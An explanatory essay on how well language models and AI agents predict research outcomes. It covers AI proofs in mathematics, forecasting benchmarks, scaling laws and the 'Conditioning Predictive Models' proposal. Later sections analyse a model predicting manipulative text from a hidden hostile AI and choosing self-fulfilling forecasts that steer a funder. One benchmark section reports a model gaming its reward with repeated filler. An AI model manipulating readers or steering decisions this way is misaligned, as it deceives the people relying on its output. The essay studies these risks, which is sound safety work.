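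Almost nobody was surprised that the hypothesis was true, but the proof made certain what had only been expected. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld had shown that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard formula by less than √x ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At 10⁸ this limit is about 7,330, and the actual difference is 754. For 10¹⁰⁰ the formula gives the first 46 or so digits of the number of primes, and we can rely on those digits without finding the primes. The random model had suggested errors of this size, but it couldn't rule out an exception at some enormous number, which is how the Mertens conjecture failed.

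Mathematicians can check the proof, but so far they have learned little from it and can hardly use it to prove anything else. Alpöge's attempt to write it out ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

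On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. Masullo's conclusion is true, but that doesn't make the argument sound. Similarly, a language model could easily write an unsound proof of something everyone believes.

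### Navier–Stokes and an expectation that came late

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Opinion on this question had less time to settle. *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (Terence Tao, 2014) constructs a modified equation that shares the main general properties of the real one and has a solution that blows up. Those properties alone therefore can't rule out blow-up, but the paper doesn't show that real Navier–Stokes flows blow up.

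By 7 September 2026, Tao (2026) had written in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that it was "now widely expected" that someone could construct a blow-up under a smooth outside force, and probably without one. OpenAI announced its solution with an outside force on 8 September. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof for the case without a force.

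Tao's forecast was right, but it is weak evidence that people can predict such results without doing the work, because most of the argument already existed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had just proved blow-up for three simpler equations, and Tao thought their method was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians were confident in the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a workable strategy for proving it, so it is the better example of judging a conjecture without a proof.

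Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, came first. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy is clear, though the paper needs rewriting. The strategy is to build, by computer, a flow that approximately repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last.

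A computer check can also establish that a theorem is true without establishing that the written proof correctly explains why. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's September result doesn't correspond to the written proof.

The answer to the Navier–Stokes problem has little practical value by itself. As Tao (2026) pointed out on 3 September, engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, and a theorem about blow-up wouldn't radically change those simulations. Tao valued the problem mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it, and warned that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

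## Experimental results predicted before the experiment

The axioms of mathematics determine whether a conjecture is true, even if nobody has found the proof. The result of an experiment also depends on facts about the world, some of which may not appear in any text a model has read. Language models can still predict some results, and since 2024 several groups have measured how often. The models' scores range from 14% to 81%, largely because the groups asked very different kinds of questions.

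### Choosing between a real abstract and an altered one

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The task is to pick the original, so guessing scores 50%.

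The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has t tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the ith one, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t).

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

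Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human average to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. All of these models are now very old.

Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the BrainBench abstracts, which could have explained their good results. The same test did find signs of memorisation for the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, provided a stronger check by training small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. A model with 124 million parameters matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them. Models trained on the same papers with every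 character in reverse order did just as well.

BrainBench is still easier than forecasting an experiment that hasn't been run, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and even the background sentences may hint at it. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, which shows that they used the rest of the abstract. They may have drawn on the description of the methods, on hints about the result, or on both.

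### Which of two research ideas will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to real forecasting. A language model reads descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its rules, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions leave out all results. Each pair comes from a paper that compared the two methods, and the winner is the one that did better on most of the benchmarks.

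The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the tool but without the extra training. To prevent leaks, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the tool returned only papers from before that date.

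For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 pairs from their own field. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, picked with hindsight, were right on 27.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished projects, which almost rules out leaks. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Leaving out ties, the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the existing method would win might also have done well, if most of the new ideas failed.

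In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark, a task they call "comparative empirical forecasting". The 10,619 training pairs came from results on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores. Training raised the model's accuracy on 869 test pairs from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. They did not test people on the task.

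Their protection against leaks was weaker. No idea appeared in both the training and test pairs, but the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so Qwen3 may already have read about the results. On a second test of 705 pairs from fields outside NLP, with results published in 2024 or later, the trained model's score fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. Part of the drop may be because this test included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the main test left out.

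Both groups asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time therefore scores 25%, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. Under this rule, the scores of about 50% from untrained models may reflect some ability, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing.

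### Open questions about new experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions came from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data, and the models could not search the web. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% asked for an answer in words and 28% asked for a number.

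One question describes two optical devices made from different crystals and asks how far the output of one will drift in 16 minutes. Answers from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels count as correct. Another question asks what will happen to fear in mice when researchers switch certain dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the brain. Its marking scheme has seven separate points.

Sehwag and colleagues tested how well models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could predict experimental results. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant fields scored about 20%. A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10 to 13%, so the weakest models were barely better than chance. The experts did worst in chemistry, where they scored 9%. Current models may do better than the ones tested.

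The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable without an experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. Since they averaged only 20%, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the most predictable group. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their stated confidence. They were more accurate on the questions the experts considered predictable, but their confidence ratings didn't reflect this difference.

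On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. The researchers measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, whereas the SciPredict models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its written ratings. But the two studies also used very different questions, so comparing them can't show whether this explains the different results.

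### Why the scores differ so much

| Study | Task | Models | Experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Real or altered abstract | 81.4% | 63.4% | 50% |
| Wen and colleagues, all pairs | Better of two AI methods | 77% | Not tested | 25% |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 NLP pairs | Better of two AI methods | 64.4% | 48.9% | 25% for models, 50% for people |
| Mule and colleagues | Better of two AI methods on one benchmark | 77.1% | Not tested | 25% |
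| Sehwag and colleagues | Outcome of a new experiment | 14–26% | About 20% | About 10–13% |

Choosing between two options requires one bit of information, because someone has already ruled out every other outcome. Predicting a number requires more. Suppose the drift of the optical device could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 100 decibels. That interval would fit about 34 ranges with the same ratio of upper to lower limit as the accepted range, so the answer carries about five bits.

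In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues found that nearly every model predicted the results of the same experiments less accurately when it had to answer in words instead of choosing from a list of options. A researcher planning new work usually has no list that contains the right answer.

Familiarity with similar experiments also affects accuracy. The models that scored 77% had trained on thousands of similar comparisons, and many AI methods are variations on a few well-known ideas. The SciPredict models had no such training, and their questions covered 33 specialised subfields. Nobody has shown how well a model would do on SciPredict with such training. In the work on AI methods, training raised scores a lot, but scores were lower in other fields and on unpublished ideas.

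### Knowledge of mechanisms or recognition of papers

A model could predict results because it has learned how the brain or a neural network works, or because it has learned which results usually appear in papers that use certain words. These explanations are hard to separate, since papers may mention a brain region together with fear because that region affects fear.

Small models trained only on neuroscience papers could match experts, so BrainBench does not seem to require elaborate reasoning. Larger models can also predict results without giving useful arguments. Mule and colleagues rewarded a model for correct predictions and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model stopped writing reasoning, and when they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. It was still right 73% of the time. Another version often claimed that an idea was better because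 it was "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates.

Other checks make the simplest kinds of pattern-matching less likely. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which hardly affected their system's accuracy. Whether the newer idea was the winner also made little difference. They had a language model suggest hundreds of other surface features the system might rely on, such as how specialised an idea sounds. On average, accuracy was 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when it had less. The system therefore seems to use some of these features, or others correlated with them, but they can't explain all its success.

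Better evidence would come from changing one detail of an experiment so that the result should reverse, a kind of test that protein models often failed. A forecast based on the mechanism should change only when the detail affects the result. Someone would have to run both versions, because the altered one may not be in the published literature.

The descriptions should also come from someone who doesn't yet know the results. In *rTaste* (2026), each AI agent commits to five experiments and then states the probability that a specified event will occur in each, before anyone runs them. Running all five also avoids publication bias. Scientists publish successes more often than failures, so a model trained on published papers may overestimate how often new methods succeed.

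*Predictive Credit* (2026) tests an explanation by measuring how much it improves forecasts of a numerical change in an experiment. An explanation that captures the mechanism should help more than an equally fluent one written for a different experiment, and should keep helping when the conditions change.

The models tested in SciPredict had much of the relevant knowledge but often failed to select it. Background facts chosen by experts improved their accuracy by about three percentage points, even though the models already had more than 70% of those facts. When the models wrote their own background notes, most did worse than with no notes.

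### A simulated year of AI papers

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) went beyond single experiments and simulated twelve months of research papers. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, started from the literature as of 1 October 2024. For each simulated day, a program chose how many papers would appear, predicted which authors would work together and selected the earlier papers they would build on. GPT-5 then wrote each paper's title and abstract, which the program added to the literature so that later simulated papers could build on them.

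To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 100 papers a month and had a language model score how similar each was to its ten closest neighbours from the same month. Across six runs of the simulation, the generated papers were consistently less diverse than the real ones. They also became less novel as the year went on, mostly because they increasingly resembled earlier generated papers. This decline largely disappeared when the researchers compared the papers only with the literature from before the simulation.

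Even though nobody could predict every paper of the coming year, papers sampled from a model with accurate probabilities would be about as varied as real ones. Unpredictability therefore doesn't explain the simulated papers' lack of diversity. The simulated teams and their choices of earlier work were more varied than the real ones, so most of the problem seems to come from what GPT-5 wrote.

The simulation also contained no experiments. Real researchers sometimes get unexpected results and change direction. GPT-5 could only invent results, and later papers treated them as findings. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to write future research papers, especially if each one builds on the last.

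The team also had GPT-5 predict the titles and abstracts of individual papers, given the titles and abstracts of the main works each one built on. On a similarity scale from 1 to 10, its predictions averaged 5.6. Submitting one of the earlier works as the prediction scored 4.3, and a paraphrase of the correct abstract scored 10. Even this modest result depended on hindsight, because GPT-5 was told which works each paper would build on.

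Large-scale trends were hard to predict too. Ajith and colleagues tried to forecast how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change. Their best simple method explained only about 17% of the variation between topics. They had not yet tried more advanced forecasting methods, but the result shows that an outcome isn't automatically predictable just because it is described coarsely.

### Scaling laws predict one kind of experiment

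Training a large language model is an expensive experiment whose result developers can partly predict using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. Developers usually predict the model's loss (the natural logarithm of its perplexity) on text it has not seen.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

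L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know whether training a smaller model on more data would have used the same computation better. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tasks.

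The formula is a successful coarse-graining that keeps two numbers and leaves out the order of the training text, the random starting weights and the billions of intermediate states. It applies only while developers keep the rest of the method much the same, since a new design or a different mix of text can change the constants. The constants are also uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI got quite different values when they refitted the formula in 2024. Their version gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so it still predicts that Chinchilla does better, but by a smaller margin.

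Researchers can extrapolate a long way with scaling laws. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. OpenAI had to run these small experiments first rather than predict from reading alone, much as a battery laboratory might test cells for a few months and extrapolate to ten years.

Specific abilities are harder to predict than the loss, which is an average over an enormous number of tokens. One task describes bets where luck made a good bet lose or a bad one win, and asks whether the bet was wise given the odds. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew larger, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it answered almost every question correctly.

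*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score the tasks. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. If the chances are independent, success on the whole task jumps from 0.1% to 35%, so a small error in predicting the improvement per token becomes a large error in predicting the ability. On multiple-choice tests, a larger model may give the right answer a higher probability and still choose wrongly, if the probability of one wrong option rises even more.

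### Ten predictions in a row

The same arithmetic applies to predictions about research. Imagine a plan with ten steps, each of which builds on the result of the one before. A model predicts each result with 77% accuracy, and its errors are independent. The probability that all ten predictions are right is

0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, the model would need to be about 93% accurate at each step.

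The 77% figure slightly understates the models' accuracy, because it counts a model as wrong whenever its two answers disagree. The trained models in the study by Mule and colleagues gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs. Guessing at random on the remaining pairs would raise their accuracy to at most about 85%, and the chance of ten correct predictions to about 20%. But accuracy would probably fall over the course of a long plan, because later steps involve less familiar questions.

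In real research, researchers correct errors as they go. If they test each prediction before moving on, and catch and correct nine out of ten wrong ones, each step is right about 98% of the time and all ten steps are right about 79% of the time. If they catch only half the errors, all ten are right 29% of the time.

A model that predicts all ten steps in advance can't correct itself in this way, because it gets no new results. It could predict several times and take the majority answer. With five independent predictions, each 77% accurate, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. But the five experts who voted on each pair of AI methods did no better than chance, and the same BrainBench questions tended to be hard for different models. People and models that learned from the same literature share many of its mistakes, which voting can't remove.

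A model can also mispredict several steps and still predict the right conclusion if many paths lead to the same answer, as with the fold of most proteins. It might even predict the conclusion with 77% accuracy without predicting any of the steps.

The 7% therefore applies to a complete and correct transcript, or to a result that needs every step to be correct. A new battery design could be such a result. If the additive has to suit the electrolyte, the coating has to suit the additive, and so on through ten choices, a single wrong prediction could make the battery fail. Building and testing a cell after the third choice would reveal an early mistake before the other seven choices depended on it.

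## Asking a language model for research from the future

A model that can predict an experiment might also predict the document that reports the result. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed using more capable future language models this way. A user might give the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask what would be observed a year later, or ask for the text of a web page dated 2050. In this method, called conditioning, the model receives real or invented observations and predicts what would accompany or follow them. Their main example was alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

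Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, had earlier suggested an extreme version called Patient Research. The model would receive observations, spaced many years apart, of a world where machine learning was banned and researchers had worked on alignment for thousands of years. Jermyn argued that if people can solve the problem at all, a perfect model would output their solution. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credits a similar strategy to a writer called Janus. Jermyn later considered what imperfect models could do, and the plans became more modest. One was to ask for the next five years of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Another was to ask what researchers five years from now would wish they had worked on today.

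### Hidden states and cameras

Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictive model as tracking hidden states, which are features of the world that it infers but never observes. The model also represents its "cameras", meaning whatever turns the world into data. A language model's camera is the whole process in which people write about events online and developers collect and filter the text. To predict a project's outcome, the model infers what the researcher probably did during the year, then predicts what the camera would record at the end.

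Later events are also evidence about earlier ones. If people dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there today. Asking a model for a page that announces a discovery therefore changes what it infers about the years before the discovery, sometimes in unwanted ways. For example, a model given the fact that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he moved home to be near family. If it also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead.

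Users can specify only observations, not the facts behind them. A security camera shows a diamond in its vault whether the diamond is still there or a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the lens. Likewise, a user can ask for a page that claims to solve a problem, but can't require the solution to be correct.

### A page from 2050 written today

No page in a model's training data comes from 2050, but some of the fiction and forecasts in it are written as if they did. The most likely explanation for a page dated 2050 may therefore be that someone wrote it recently. If so, the model should predict what a present-day writer would imagine.

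Hubinger and colleagues thought the models of the time mostly did this, though their evidence was weak. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

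Models trained only on old text offer another way to study the question, because people know what happened next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, and predicts that a second world war is unlikely. This world resembles 1930. A small model might give the same answer even if it were predicting the real 2026 as well as it could, so the answer doesn't show whether talkie was doing that.

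Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. As a harder test, they suggest checking whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

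Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to make a model predict the real future. Developers could train it on texts in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. But most of those predictions would look only a short way ahead, and the skill might not extend to decades. Developers could also label every training document with its true date and web address, then ask for a document with a future date. The model might still treat the future date as false, so developers would have to keep false labels out of the training data. Both methods affect which document the model predicts without giving it the knowledge to write that document.

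### What fills the missing years

To predict a real page from 2050, the model has to infer what researchers will have found by then, but it needn't reconstruct every day. Hubinger and colleagues expected models to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events more coarsely. Jermyn argued that a model that follows events step by step needs twice the computation to cover twice as many years, but that a cleverer model could probably compress the history and need less.

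A predictive model can know the outcome of long research without simulating it if the outcome doesn't depend on most of the history, as with the shape of a folded protein. But the proposal gives no reason to think research in general has such shortcuts. Without a shortcut, a model will still produce a page, and its value depends on what the user asked for.

Suppose the battery funder asks the model for the final report of the ten-year programme, and the model gives the second electrolyte a 50% chance of winning, the third 30% and the first 20%. A single sampled report will name the second electrolyte half the time. Whichever electrolyte it names, the report will present the result as firmly as a real paper would, with invented measurements to support it. The funder could estimate the odds by sampling a hundred reports and counting the winners, but this would only produce an ordinary forecast.

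Anyone can check certain answers, such as the prime factors of a number. A model that can't factor a 2,048-bit number would still print two numbers of about the right length if asked for a future page that lists its factors. For 10,403, a much smaller number, it might give 43 × 241. That product is 10,363, which has the right length, first two digits and last digit. Multiplying the two numbers exposes the error but doesn't help find the correct factors, 101 and 103.

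An argument is easier to fake. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that there was no single solution and described what one might involve. When they presented the same title as that of a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that was more convincing but had no more substance. The model claimed that the report contained a full solution and outlined its contents, but didn't give the solution. Current models write far better arguments, but asking them for a solution they can't work out still encourages them to write something that only resembles one.

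*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Discoveries are by definition absent from the training data, so a model has to pick them out from statements it has never seen, most of which are false. The paper assumes that discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, but this frontier also contains some hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

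A transcript would be the most misleading, because every broken instrument and failed run in it would be invented. Nobody could check these details against the real programme, which wouldn't have happened yet, and errors in them would reveal little about whether the conclusion is right.

### What proof-checking and replication miss

A proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however well written. It catches nearly all proofs that only look correct, if someone has checked that the formal statement means what people think it means. But it also rejects a promising idea with one missing step, just as it rejects nonsense.

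Hubinger and colleagues doubted that proof-checking could make their proposal safe. They noted that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. No proof can establish that an electrolyte will last ten years, for example. They also expected checking systems to have weaknesses that a hostile author could exploit, especially if people read the output.

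For claims about materials, the equivalent check is replication. A laboratory can mix the electrolyte and measure it, which catches false claims about how it behaves under the conditions tested. The tests might miss a toxic gas that the battery releases only in a crash, or a failure that begins in year nine. The electrolyte may also work for a different reason from the one the page gives, and the explanation will then mislead whoever designs the next electrolyte.

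Testing the model's recipes can also use up the time that the prediction saved. If one in fifty recipes works and each test takes three months, finding one that works takes fifty tests on average. Run one at a time, those tests would take twelve and a half years, longer than the original programme. Fifty laboratories, each testing one recipe, could finish in three months, so a weak predictor is useful mainly when tests are quick or can run in parallel.

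### Writing out the steps means doing the research

Hubinger and colleagues thought it highly likely that any competitive use of predictive models would need sequential reasoning, such as a chain of thought, rather than having the model produce difficult research in one step. They said that writing out steps gives the model evidence that the author it is predicting reasons well, and splits one hard prediction into many easier ones, which gives the model more computation to work with.

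A language model that can't directly predict the last page of a mathematician's notebook could predict the first line, then the second line given the first, and so on. If the lines are sound and lead to a proof, the model has done the mathematics by the time it reaches the last page. Naming a future mathematician in the prompt may still improve the work by indicating what standard of reasoning to imitate, but it doesn't remove any of the steps. Experimental research also requires measurements, such as tests of a battery, and writing more steps can't replace them.

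Imitating a person also creates a serious problem, according to the paper. People break a question into parts that suit human abilities, and a model might do better with different parts. The user could ask for a person with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model, but the model might then predict that the author is an AI.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows how much effort such a result can take, even with a very capable model. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the problem as, in its simplest terms, a yes-or-no question. OpenAI pursued both answers instead of starting from a predicted one. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

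Nearly 100 agents first solved the related problem for the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

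The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done as much work as a single agent could in a century. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, which is consistent with the executives' figure.

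The proof may not have required as much work as these figures suggest. Many agents must have followed approaches that failed, and a better model might need far fewer tokens. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them a head start. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using OpenAI's tools on related problems. OpenAI considered it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from this use had improved its models. It said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

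Even so, the agents worked through intermediate results, shared them and built on them, as human researchers do. People had been working on the problem for about 90 years, and the agents took only 88 hours because many of them did the research very fast in parallel. A user who had instead asked the same model to write the abstract of the future paper would have received a guess at the outcome and perhaps a plausible strategy.

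### When the likeliest author is an AI

The more impressive the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict that an AI produced it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to finding the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would probably have been human, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. GPT-3.5 once ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. Attributing impressive work to an AI is much more reasonable now that AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics.

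The model might attribute the page to an AI, which is dangerous if that AI is hostile, because the model would then predict text written to manipulate its readers. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to people publishing a full solution to alignment within a year, and a one-in-10,000 probability to a powerful hostile AI already existing in secret. Hubinger and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that such an AI could fake whatever observation the user specifies. The page is then 100 times as likely to come from the hostile AI as from honest researchers, which gives a 99% probability that the hostile AI wrote it. If the user instead asks for a modest advance that people have a 1% chance of publishing, that probability falls to about 1%.

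This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Nobody should trust even a person who is trying to write what a hostile AI would write, and a convincing solution with a hidden flaw is easier to produce than a correct one. Recent progress could raise or lower the risk. Systems like the one that solved Navier–Stokes give the model a harmless explanation for a surprisingly good result, but they also make a powerful hostile system more plausible than it was in 2023.

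One of several remedies Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to add observations that make advanced AI unlikely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. This can reduce the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one already exists. If the model assigns the disaster a lower probability than a hidden AI that fakes the news of it, the remedy backfires.

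Another option is to train the model only on text from before advanced AI seemed plausible. Work with old text shows that a cutoff is hard to enforce. Levine and colleagues filtered their training data, but talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts and still found it difficult to eliminate later information completely. Their model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model with about half as many parameters. A cutoff of 2015 would allow far more training data than one of 1913, but would still exclude everything researchers have learned since. Telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff isn't a reliable substitute,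 according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn to predict only human authors. But they would have to find every such text, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

Dividing the research into many short predictions would leave less time for a hostile AI to appear in any of them. But users can't safely feed the results of one prediction into the next. A year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing after a year, so it again suggests that an AI wrote it. This remedy therefore suits problems that many people can work on separately, but not long chains of dependent steps, where a prediction would be most valuable. The total risk also grows with the number of predictions. If each one independently has a 1% chance of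 imitating a hostile AI, a hundred predictions have a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

The last remedy is to ask only for research that people could finish within a few years. Hubinger and colleagues thought careful conditioning might safely elicit anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, perhaps five years. They expected the method to fail beyond that, because a model asked for something no humans could do would have to predict an AI.

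### Predictions that people read

A published prediction can also change the outcome. If the funder reads that the second electrolyte will perform best, the programme may spend most of its money testing that one. The final report could then name the second even if the third was better, because the programme made too few measurements of the third to show this.

A model that took this effect into account could have several accurate predictions to choose from. Suppose the programme has a 90% chance of reporting success with the second electrolyte if the funder sees a high forecast and invests, and a 30% chance if the funder sees a low forecast and doesn't. Either a 90% or a 30% forecast would be accurate once the funder had read it. The 90% forecast would lose an average of 0.47 bits and the 30% forecast 0.88 bits, because the result is less uncertain if the funder invests. A model that chose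 its predictions to get the best score would therefore steer the funder towards investing, whether or not that was a good idea.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same incentive on a larger scale, since a highly predictable world needn't be good for people. They don't claim that training produces a model with this incentive. The model's predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking the effects of its predictions into account.

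The Navier–Stokes result began with a rumour that worked much like a self-fulfilling prediction. On 1 September, OpenAI heard that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which helped prompt it to try its new model on all the open ones. Its agents had solved Navier–Stokes by the time it learned that the rumour was related to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem. Willison asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of AI work to find it first. A convincing model-written page dated 2050 could prompt the same kind of effort, even if the model had invented the result.

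One remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. People could commit in advance to discarding the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask what would happen if it did. A random event agreed on in advance is a more plausible reason to ignore a powerful model than an unexplained decision. But the model might assign some probability to someone having tampered with the generator, and other AI systems might guess the discarded prediction and act on it. Asking only about the past prevents the prediction from directly affecting the outcome, but relies on the same difficult cutoffs as before. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that users would probably have to specify a world with no powerful AI at all, which is hard to make believable for the reasons above.

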